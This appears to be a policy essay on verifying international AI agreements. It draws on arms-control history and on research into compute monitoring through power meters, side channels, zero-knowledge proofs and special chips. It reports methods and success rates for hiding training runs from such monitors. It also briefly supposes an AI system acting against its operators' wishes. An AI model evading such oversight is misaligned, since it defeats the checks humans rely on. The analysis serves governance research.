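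States already tend to underspend on precautions whose benefits others share. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this gets worse when tests by the loser of the race can also cause a disaster. They compare this with air pollution, where states have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxides since 1985, partly because the state making the cuts keeps more of the benefit from cutting sulphur. A laboratory's precautions against an engineered epidemic are more like cuts to nitrogen oxides, because more of the benefit goes to other states.

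The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging precedent for an agreement among many states. Nearly every country joined it and phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The economist Scott Barrett argues, as Gan notes, that environmental treaties work when their terms make it in each country's own interest to join and comply. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out and by setting up a fund to help poorer members pay for substitutes.

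An AI agreement could copy both terms. Members could refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders and give members without large laboratories access to scientific models. The agreement might also need far fewer members at first, because few countries can make advanced chips and none has a complete domestic supply chain for the best ones. But those countries would also have to control rented computing power, as the United States is trying to do with its November 2026 rule.

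The ozone treaty is a weaker comparison for a moratorium on superintelligence than for limits on a few dangerous biological tools. A country that kept making ozone-destroying chemicals could earn some money, but it could not use them to dominate the others, and members had years to respond. Manufacturers could also switch to substitutes. Limits on biological tools are similar because scientists could often use safer tools, and a state that cheated would be unlikely to gain lasting power over its rivals.

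States could also reduce the number of rivals by forming blocs, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. In their model, going from three teams to two makes the race safer in most circumstances. But if the followers pooled their chips, they might catch a leader that had paused much sooner than any of them could alone. A leader considering a pause might therefore prefer three weak rivals to one strong bloc.

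Blocs can also make it hard to share control of an agreement. In one design that Aarne and Petrie discuss, the rules built into AI chips expire unless the participating powers approve an update or an extension. If a single power could extend the old rules, it could publicly agree to stricter ones and secretly keep using the old ones in some of its data centres. Requiring a majority would prevent this, but with only three powers, any two could threaten to let the third's chips shut down unless it met their demands.

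## Whether compliance can be checked without exposing secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, question the usual explanation of arms races, which is that states keep arming because they fear their rivals would cheat on an agreement. They argue that this fear cannot fully explain arming, because a state could remove it by giving its rival's inspectors access to any place at any time. The inspectors would catch a breach at once, and the rival could then respond as it would have done without an agreement. If both sides allowed this, neither would need to trust the other, and even bitter enemies would save the cost of arming. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016.

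States refuse such access because inspectors who verify compliance can also learn secrets useful to an adversary. An officer who comes to count bombers, for example, also sees where the base keeps its fuel. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

### What an agreement has to satisfy

Monitoring under an agreement has to reveal enough that the chance of being caught deters cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement (the security requirement).

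Unilateral monitoring relies on a state's own sources, such as satellites and spies, to check a rival. It raises no new security problem, because states would use these against rivals anyway. Cooperative monitoring, such as site visits and declarations, needs the inspected state's consent and involves a trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly arm and the other watches it. Their Proposition 2 says that an agreement without inspections can hold only if

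δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

where

- τ (tau) is the chance in each period that unilateral monitoring detects secret arming;
- λ (lambda) is the chance that one period's effort produces the new weapons;
- S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war;
- G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if its rival caught and punished it;
- k is the cost of one period's effort;
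- δ (delta), slightly below 1, is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one.

The left side is the most a state that cheats can lose, S, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered, either by the monitors or because the new weapons appear. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

As an invented example, suppose the two states are dividing something worth 20. A conflict would leave the monitoring state with 12 and the other with 6, so S is 2. New weapons would raise the other state's prospects from 6 to 16, so G is 10. If δ is 0.95, λ is 0.05 and k is 0.2, the temptation is 0.275, and satellites and spies need about a 10% chance of detecting cheating in each period to deter it. If the other state could arm twice as fast (λ = 0.1), they would need about a 33% chance.

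If unilateral monitoring falls short, the arming state can admit inspectors. But what they learn may improve the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict. In this example, once those prospects rise from 12 to more than about 13.7, no division of the 20 satisfies both states, because the monitoring state would want so much that the other would rather expel the inspectors and arm.

An agreement can fail because inspection visits are too few and brief to convince the rival, or because they are unlimited and expose the inspected state's secrets. If the rival needs more access than the inspected state can safely give, no agreement is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

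Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, some agreement would always work, however quickly a cheat could arm. This is probably too optimistic for a pause in AI development, because their model assumes that the monitoring state can respond as fast under an agreement as without one. Laboratories that have stopped training would need time to restart, and in Gan's scenario a two-month restart considerably shortened the life of an agreement.

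Under this theory, rivalry can still block an agreement by making inspections dangerous. A secret is dangerous only in the hands of someone who might use it, so the same inspection is more dangerous between enemies than between friends. Some inspections are also much more dangerous than others. Weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian products need more intrusive checks, and any check is more dangerous when other secrets are at the same site. For example, a ban on producing nuclear material requires visits to a few large plants, whereas a ban on turning the material into bombs could require visits to many military bases.

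### Weapons that rivals could count from outside

The treaties signed in Washington and London between the world wars limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships without inspections. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one "from one source or another" before long. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but governments thought it would matter little. The treaties held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, when political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon them.

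The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspectors could have checked such limits, since Allied supervisors had done so in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. Even the French, who were inclined to be strict with Germany, admitted that the supervision had worked.

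Britain refused to accept similar inspections because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain wanted to hide the shortage from France as well as from possible enemies, because it had promised under the Treaty of Locarno to defend France against a German attack, and France might have stopped believing the promise if it had known. American officials worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

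This is probably Coe and Vaynman's best comparison, because the weapons differed while the governments, years and rivalries were much the same. In an online appendix, they consider the alternative explanation that states simply preferred to limit offensive weapons. Negotiators argued about which weapons were offensive, but each state tended to describe the ones it relied on as defensive, and there is little evidence in the records that the distinction decided anything. But battleships were also very expensive, which gave governments another reason to limit them first.

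In 1964, during the Cold War, the United States proposed to freeze the two superpowers' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. In private, American officials disliked them too, because Soviet inspectors might learn how American warheads worked.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, which relied on satellites to check compliance. Satellites could reliably detect launchers but not the missiles themselves, so the two governments limited silos and submarines, which they could check without inspections.

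In 1964 the Soviet Union had fewer weapons and a freeze would have kept it behind, so better satellites cannot explain the whole difference. Coe and Vaynman mention this in a footnote, but it deserves more weight. A state that is catching up has a reason to refuse a freeze even if nobody asks to see its secrets.

### Iraq's refusal of inspectors

Between 1990 and 2003 the United States sanctioned, bombed and finally invaded Iraq, largely to end its pursuit of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Investigators later found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Both countries would have been better off if Iraq had proved its disarmament and the United States had left it alone.

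Unilateral monitoring was not good enough to support such a deal. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War, and afterwards it hid most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. To be sure that Iraq had disarmed, inspectors had to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and question his Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes.

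But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him from assassination. The United States was meanwhile helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that almost all of Iraq's obstruction of inspectors occurred at sites connected with Saddam's safety. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons to hide.

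Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted the inspections and the war would not have happened. The evidence about Iraq's motives is fairly strong, but the claim about the war is less certain. Iraq intended to restart its programmes, so inspectors would have had to stay indefinitely. A government already trying to overthrow Saddam might also have found another reason to continue. The case shows that an innocent state can behave like a guilty one. This would be a serious problem if a laboratory refused to open its records after an alarm about AI.

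### Redesigned inspections for intermediate-range missiles

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is the most encouraging case, because the two sides changed the inspection terms until both could accept them. Trucks could move these missiles at night, so satellites could not reliably count them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, American negotiators asked to inspect any site connected with missiles "anytime, anywhere".

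The Soviet Union rejected the US inspection proposal, and the United States gradually realised that it could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have gained access to plants that made stealth aircraft and advanced radar. According to Coe and Vaynman, officials nicknamed the idea "Fruit Loops" because it would have opened even the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA suggested having no inspections.

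One Soviet plant made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had the same first stage and looked alike from outside, but an inspector who opened every container would have learned a great deal about the permitted missile. American engineers therefore designed an X-ray scanner for the plant's exit that measured the second stage through the closed container. The scan showed whether the missile was an SS-20 and revealed little else. Each country agreed to permanent monitoring of only one production plant, along with more limited inspections elsewhere.

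The new procedures could not catch every violation, but both governments judged that they would catch enough. The Soviets remained wary and later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

Besides the scanner, the Soviet leadership's view of inspections also changed. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the Soviet general staff warned that foreign inspectors would "see all that shame" in the army's disorganised divisions. The political leaders outvoted him because they had decided that inspections would embarrass the army without making the country much weaker. By 1987 they were proposing more intrusive checks than Washington wanted. This fits Jervis's view that arms control succeeded under Gorbachev mainly because the Soviet Union had changed. The severity of the trade-off between inspection and secrecy is therefore partly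 a matter of judgement, and a new government can reach a different view of the risk of exposing the same secrets.

### How much of history the theory explains

According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, adjusted for inflation. They claim only that the trade-off was probably responsible for a substantial part of the failures, so the figure does not mean that the trade-off caused 40% of the spending.

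The cases were chosen to cover different periods, weapons and kinds of state, and they don't include every negotiation that succeeded or failed. The evidence for how severe the trade-off was also comes partly from what officials said at the time. An official who opposed a treaty for other reasons could easily give spying as the objection, and the United States sometimes proposed inspections because it expected Moscow to refuse them and look unreasonable.

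Some smaller cases support the theory. In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to lose, while a dispute over inspections helped keep underground explosions out of the 1963 test ban. There is good evidence that fear of exposure has often blocked agreements, but much weaker evidence that it was usually the main obstacle.

### What AI monitoring would reveal

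*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the theory to AI. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computing. Neither country would have to stop its runs. He assumes that both want warning of the other's runs, which is plausible only if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly.

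From outside, a large data centre is about as easy to find as a battleship under construction. It contains thousands of chips, uses a great deal of power and needs heavy cooling. What happens inside is harder to determine, because the same machines may serve chatbot users one day and an intelligence agency the next. The inspectors would have three main kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | What else a rival might learn |
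|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | The most computing a site could do | How the owner used the chips, and whether there are more elsewhere | How quickly the country could expand a project, and which parts it lacks |
| Power use | When the machines were busy, and perhaps whether they were training a model | How much computing they did | When the site breaks down, and the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments |
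| Training records | The size of a declared run | Whether the records are complete, and what the finished model can do | How the laboratory organises its most valuable work |

The trade-off should be milder for AI than for missiles in one respect, because private companies own many of the data centres. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky at civilian sites with no role in national security. The Genesis Mission loses part of this advantage because it puts civilian science on a platform shared with nuclear weapons laboratories. Governments could keep more of the advantage by running civilian research on separate computers.

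### How better analysis can leave less room for agreement

Better data-analysis software would help inspectors spot a forbidden training run, but Daley points out that it would also help them learn other things from the same data. Short reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers, the reports might reveal when the laboratory's next model is due. The inspected state also has to worry about what its rival could do with stored data in a few years.

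To use invented figures, suppose a state must disclose 40% of its computing records to convince its rival and can safely disclose up to 60%. Better analysis might reduce the amount needed to 30%. If it also reduced the safe amount to 25%, agreement would become impossible even though monitoring had improved. If the safe amount fell only to 45%, agreement would still be possible. Daley's warning therefore depends on how far each amount falls, and nobody has measured either.

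There is some reason to expect the safe limit to fall faster, because evidence of a forbidden run is most useful before the run ends, while a rival can keep searching the same records for secrets long afterwards. But AI methods become outdated quickly, so many of those secrets will soon lose their value.

Daley thinks that fear of spying and doubt about compliance can reinforce each other. A state that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other state use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the first state more afraid of spying. This sequence is plausible, and parts of it occurred in the nuclear talks, but there is not yet an AI agreement with serious checks to test it on.

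Technology can also help by improving unilateral monitoring, which avoids the trade-off. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) proposes three questions about any new technology: whether it lets a state see more without its rival's consent, whether inspectors can prove they collect only what they agreed to collect, and whether it makes cheating easier to hide. AI does badly on the second question because it is hard to show a rival what a program will infer from a dataset. Vaynman is fairly pessimistic overall, though she expects better satellites to make some agreements easier.

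Daley proposes what he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the proof of compliance from everything else, so that protecting secrets doesn't depend only on inspectors promising to ignore them. The inspected state should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The missile scanner came close to this. Daley says it is still conjecture whether monitors of AI computing could do the same against a determined state.

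### Measuring power from outside the chips

Of the tools researchers have tested for monitoring AI, the power meter is most like the missile scanner. Inspectors can attach one to a cable without seeing any code or data, and the operator's software cannot falsify the reading.

A power meter is a poor measure of how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026) explain that the energy an operation needs depends on the type of numbers it uses, the voltage and other things the operator controls. Suppose a declared operation could use anywhere from 1 to 1.5 units of energy, and a simpler hidden one uses 0.5. The inspector has to accept a reading of 1.5 for each declared operation. An operator who uses only 1 unit per declared operation can then hide one extra operation for each, provided the chips have time to run both.

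Using measurements on Nvidia's A100 chip, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that in the worst case a meter could miss hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine can do at full speed on the declared kind of computation. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip works faster with simpler numbers. A real operator might not reach this upper limit, but a schedule designed to keep energy use unchanged still hid at least 41%.

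With the tightest restrictions considered, the limit falls to 5.9%. Inspectors could get closer to it by, for instance, rerunning the declared work under known conditions. That would presumably require the operator's code and data, or a trusted machine that could process both without revealing them. More accurate checks would therefore bring back the problem the meter was supposed to avoid.

Meters may be much better at showing whether a site is training a large model at all. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chips that answer users' questions have no such rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a program to find the rhythm even when it drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the program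 detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

Only one of the eight ways tested to hide the training worked well. An operator who drastically varied the amount of work in each step could escape notice in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the program still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small tests, this method also needed 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model, which would slow a cheat considerably.

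All the power readings in this experiment were simulated, so the results may not hold in a real data centre. Other programs with a regular cycle can also cause false alarms, which could be a nuisance for scientists if some of their simulations have such a cycle.

If the results hold, negotiators would do better to ban undeclared training at certain sites than to limit total computing there. The SALT I negotiators made a similar choice when they limited the launchers that satellites could detect.

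Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used real measurements, but only from one chip, an Nvidia H200. They clamped a probe around its power cables and made 930 five-second recordings as it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their software distinguished between training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it.

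The software was less reliable against an operator who made small changes to a model between long periods of ordinary use. It caught this method 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time after Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to look for a brief dip in power. The four evasion methods they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Gargiulo and Kulp also give a good reason for a state to refuse such a probe. Other researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out the design of AI models, copy their weights and reconstruct what users typed. A rival's inspector could collect the same kind of signal while officially checking for training.

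Gargiulo and Kulp found that the software worked almost as well when it used only one in every 256 measurements. Inspectors might therefore partly solve the problem by using a much slower probe that can recognise training but picks up fewer secrets, much as the missile scanner measured only what the treaty required. They did not test how much a slower probe would still reveal, and somebody should do so before either government accepts one.

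### Proofs, special chips and inspectors

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof can show compliance without exposing secrets. It lets someone check a claim while learning nothing else about the hidden data, as *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains. For example, a laboratory could prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the run's size. Researchers have developed a similar idea for nuclear warheads that lets inspectors confirm two objects are identical without learning how either one works.

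Such a proof covers only the claim it states, so it does not show that the laboratory has no other computers. Some existing proofs are also easy to fool. Kimpson and colleagues cite work showing that a "hollow" model can easily pass a zero-knowledge test meant to confirm that a real model is running. According to Daley, researchers have measured and reduced the information that leaks from six limited verification tasks, which is useful progress but far from a system that could monitor a country.

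In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie propose chips that could confirm that a training run met agreed rules on size and safety tests without revealing the exact size or scores. If only a few of these chips were available, states could reserve them for testing finished models. Both states would have to believe that nobody had tampered with the chips, and Kimpson and colleagues say that the tamper-resistant parts needed for trustworthy readings do not yet exist.

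Ordinary inspections are available now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls them the most straightforward method, but notes that they take a lot of labour and do not provide continuous monitoring. It also reports that the strictest form of AI audit, which is meant to detect deliberate deception, is not yet feasible.

Meters, proofs and special chips mostly help at sites that inspectors already know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods and treats the search for secret projects as a separate task. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines more than 20 methods into six layers. A combination would be harder to fool than any one method, but each added method gives inspectors more information that the inspected state may want to keep secret.

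### Who should see the evidence

An international body could inspect both countries and tell each only whether the other had complied. Coe and Vaynman say this would in principle remove the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets. But both countries would have to trust the body to report violations and keep secrets, and the CIA's use of inspectors in Iraq suggests that they would find it hard to trust the body with their secrets.

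*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it learned, unfiltered, so that each could reach its own conclusion. Neither government would have to trust the body's judgement, but each would have to let the other study all the evidence from its laboratories. This seems acceptable only if both governments are so afraid of superintelligence that they care much less about protecting their secrets.

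Filtering would probably work better for a more modest agreement. A slow power meter might be enough to check a ban on undeclared training at known sites. Checking a limit on a country's total computing would require much more access, as well as a way to find hidden data centres.

Governments can test such methods before they have a treaty. The Pentagon asked engineers for ways to monitor missile plants in late 1983, just after the first round of missile talks had collapsed, and the engineers built a full-scale test site before the treaty was ready. Daley recommends that American and Chinese experts begin testing AI monitors in parallel or through unofficial contacts, to learn what the monitors detect and what they leak. He says a group of scientists spent two decades developing the checks for a complete nuclear test ban, and warns that AI is advancing too quickly to take that long again.

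## Whether limits can spare ordinary science

Monitors need a rule that specifies what to look for, but in AI for science, the forbidden work may look almost the same as a search for a new drug. Governments want the medicines, materials and energy that such research could bring, and they will resist a limit that blocks them along with the dangerous work.

A rule that also stops useful research can change the kind of problem states face. In the earlier illustration with a prize of R = 3, each state preferred to hold back if the other did. Suppose the only available rule also stops research worth 2 to each state that obeys it. Mutual restraint is then worth −2 to each state instead of 0, while a state that races alone keeps its research and still gets −1. Each state now does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would still prefer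 mutual restraint, at −2, to a mutual race, at −6. A narrower rule that stopped research worth only 0.5 to each state would leave the stag hunt as it was.

### Distinguishability and integration

Nearly all technology is dual use to some degree, yet states have limited warships, aircraft and nuclear materials. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties of technologies to explain why some are easier to limit than others.

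Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military and civilian versions develop along the same path, how states deploy them, and how quickly an owner can convert one into the other. When the two are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to see more to be sure nobody is cheating.

Inspections are riskier for the country being inspected when a technology is more integrated, meaning more widely spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. An inspector who visits a factory to check that it makes no armed drones may also learn how the country makes all its other drones.

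| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Prediction | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Few obstacles to agreement | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| Easy to tell apart | High | Agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections | 16 | Warships, aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | Narrow agreements with intrusive inspections | 6 | Nuclear technology |
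| Hard to tell apart | High | A "dead zone" where agreements fail | 5 | Biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons |

To test these predictions, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 cases. They graded each case on both properties, then looked at whether states had reached agreements, what checks the agreements contained and what negotiators had argued about. The only agreement they found in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which they count as support for the theory because nobody can properly verify compliance with it.

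That makes the theory hard to refute in the dead zone, since a missing agreement and a weak one both count as support. The grades are also Vaynman and Volpe's own judgements. More importantly for AI, they left out technologies that only help to make or improve weapons, such as microprocessors and manufacturing methods, and much of AI for science is of that kind. They used the theory to forecast that AI falls in the dead zone, but did not test AI as one of their cases.

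### Missiles in silos and microbes in laboratories

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its long-range missiles, so the inspections that Moscow rejected in 1964 would have covered civilian space centres as well as military bases. By the early 1970s the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, while the missiles sat in hardened underground silos. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence could easily tell the two apart. The superpowers could then limit missiles and leave space exploration alone.

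Vaynman and Volpe give this change much of the credit for the missile agreements of the 1970s, whereas Coe and Vaynman emphasise better satellites. Both changes happened in the same few years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

In space technology, by contrast, civilian and military uses were hard to separate. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the late 1970s both superpowers were developing such craft. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans replied that the shuttle was a civilian craft but struggled to prove it. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

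Biotechnology resembles the shuttle much more than the silo. The organisms are microscopic, and the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon. Since the molecular biology discoveries of the 1950s, the technology has also spread through medicine, farming and industry.

But chemistry is nearly as widespread as biology, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe put chemistry in an easier category because armed forces confined chemical weapons to specialised units, but they say this was also true of biological weapons. The number of suspicious sites probably explains the difference better, and American officials cited it when they rejected inspections for biology.

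### Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents only for purposes and in quantities that peaceful work cannot justify (Cross, 2021). This spares vaccine research, but it also means that whether a flask of anthrax is legal can depend on why somebody grew it.

Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, and the idea gained support after President Nixon renounced them in November 1969. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, the Soviet Union first wanted one treaty to cover both chemical and biological weapons. It accepted a separate one in 1971, but only without verification. Moscow feared that spies would pose as inspectors, while Washington feared a hidden Soviet programme, according to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025). The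 Federation of American Scientists reports that France abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the text, partly because it thought the controls were inadequate. France was right, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a very large secret weapons programme.

A second attempt came closer. From 1995, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol under which states would declare some of their laboratories and accept visits. By July 2001 they had a 218-page draft. More than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states wanted to use it as the basis for a decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said no changes could make it acceptable.

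Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, said that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and that the list kept changing. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so an undeclared plant is itself suspicious, whereas almost any sizeable biology laboratory could do weapons work. The declared sites would be a rather arbitrary selection, and inspectors would see only a sample of them.

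Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 10,000 relevant laboratories and declares 500 of them, and that inspectors visit 50 of the declared ones each year. A secret project in a randomly chosen laboratory has a 0.5% chance of being visited that year. If the government hides the project in an undeclared laboratory, the chance is zero. In the earlier illustration with a prize of 5, monitors needed about a 14% chance of catching a cheat to deter cheating.

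Mahley also thought visits would reveal too much. A drug company's production capacity can show how large a market it expects, and its equipment layout can show why it is more efficient than its competitors. The United States had the largest biodefence programme any participant had described, and he did not want to expose it.

Mahley's argument fits Vaynman and Volpe's theory closely, but some of the obstacles were political. Several delegations cared more about access to technology than about inspections, and one wanted members to dissolve the export-control groups that restrict sales of biological equipment. Mahley also doubted that the Senate would ratify the resulting agreement.

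A new American administration had taken office in January 2001, and its secretary of state, Colin Powell, claimed that the Clinton administration would probably have rejected the protocol too. Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* reports that Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, replied that the Clinton administration would have "embraced" the text. The introduction to Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001) records that James Leonard, who had negotiated the original convention for the United States, told Congress that completing even an imperfect protocol would make the country safer. According to the Acronym Institute, the United States went further in December, when it used the last afternoon of a review conference to propose ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference then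 broke up without a result.

Rivalry explains why the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors much better than it explains why the protocol to add inspections failed in 2001. By then the Soviet Union had been gone for a decade, and the United States, with no equal rival, was the only participant that did not support the protocol. A country with a large biotechnology industry may therefore refuse inspections even when it is not competing with anyone. Verified limits on AI in biology would still be difficult if relations between the United States and China improved. But technology did not make the 2001 outcome inevitable, since two sets of American officials came to opposite conclusions about the same text.

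Secrecy also had a drawback that Mahley largely ignored in his statement. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001) argued that biodefence work would reassure other states if governments routinely declared it, but alarm them if it leaked. The same probably applies to AI work at national laboratories.

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties but still no independent inspection body, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026). *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, calls for new measures that also cover risks from AI.

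### Three examples from AI for science

A protein-design model is even harder to classify than a microbe. The same model can propose an enzyme for a medicine or a more stable toxin, depending only on the request. Inspectors could test what it can design, but the tests would not show how its owner has used it. The secrets that inspection could expose are probably more commercial than military, such as a drug company's unpublished measurements, so inspection would be less dangerous to the state, though the company would still object.

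Inspectors have more to examine in an automated laboratory because it is a physical place. A robot that mixes powders for batteries cannot grow a virus, and inspectors could confirm this by checking its supplies and ventilation. If a robot handles bacteria, its operators could switch from a harmless strain to a dangerous one overnight. Inspectors might find the switch in the robot's logs, but sharing those logs would also reveal every failed recipe to a competitor. Automated laboratories are also likely to spread, since the Genesis order directs the Energy Department to review robotic sites for AI-directed manufacturing as well as experiments.

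A national-laboratory computer that also serves weapons work is the hardest of the three to inspect, because its workload is hidden, as in any data centre, and some of it is a military secret. In December 2025 the Energy Department asked companies for ideas on AI models for science and, separately, on AI for national security, according to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025). Aerospace Corporation's *NASA, DOD and Others Join Energy Department-Led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the Defense Department joined the mission the following July. Governments could largely undo this mixing by using separate computers for science and weapons work, but they can't change how hard microbes are to see.

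For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they own. They admit that this approach is weak because other states can respond only after the damage is done. That might be tolerable for most cyber attacks, but it would be a poor way to deal with an engineered epidemic.

### Limits by purpose, field and computing power

A limit based on purpose, like the one in the Biological Weapons Convention, allows nearly all research. It would miss a government that lied about its purpose. It would also miss accidents, because a scientist who makes a virus more contagious to study vaccines has a peaceful purpose. An AI system that acted against its operators' wishes would not break a rule about what the operators intended.

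A limit by field could restrict certain tools or work on listed pathogens. Inspectors could check this more easily, but it would fall hardest on vaccine researchers, who need much of the knowledge an attacker would need. It would also miss pathogens nobody had thought to list and general chatbots that had learned enough biology from ordinary text to help an attacker.

The United States has not settled where to draw the line between restricted and ordinary research. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to replace the withdrawn policy on dual-use biological research. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) reports that several of the changes he ordered were still unfinished that December. It adds that federal rules may not cover a private scientist who uses a government model to plan experiments in a private laboratory. Until the United States settles these rules,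 it would find it difficult to propose a line to China.

A limit on computing power can be applied without judging anyone's motives, and most laboratories would never reach a high threshold. But biological models can be much smaller than chatbots and still be dangerous, so President Biden's order of October 2023 set a separate reporting threshold for them. Developers had to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A limit on training also does nothing about the misuse of existing models, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

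| | Limit by purpose | Limit on listed biological work | High limit on computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-design model | Allowed until someone uses it for a weapon | Restricted | Probably too small to count |
| Automated laboratory for battery materials | Allowed | Not affected | Not affected |
| National-laboratory computer | Allowed for peaceful work | Restricted only for some biology | Restricted for the largest training runs |

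No single limit fits all the dangers. A cap on computing power suits the danger of losing control of a very capable model, and would spare most scientists. For engineered pathogens, it may be better to control the step where a design is turned into physical material. Most researchers who want to make a new protein order the DNA for it from a company, which can check the order against known toxins and viruses. Governments could agree on common rules for these checks without opening any weapons laboratories to inspection. The checks would be incomplete, because a program might design a toxin unlike anything on the list, but they would place very little burden on ordinary science.

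### Joint science as a way to build trust

Some researchers hope that rivals who do science together will find it easier to agree on safety. In November 2025, 29 AI researchers called for a multinational effort to develop AI. Science|Business' *As Trump launches the Genesis Mission, experts ask* reports that one of them, Holger Hoos, estimated the necessary budget at about $10 billion. By comparison, the European Union's RAISE programme started with €107 million for two years.

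But the researchers' main aim is to make other countries less dependent on American and Chinese technology. A centre that left out both powers would do little to build trust between them. If it built frontier models, it would also add a competitor, which usually increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race.

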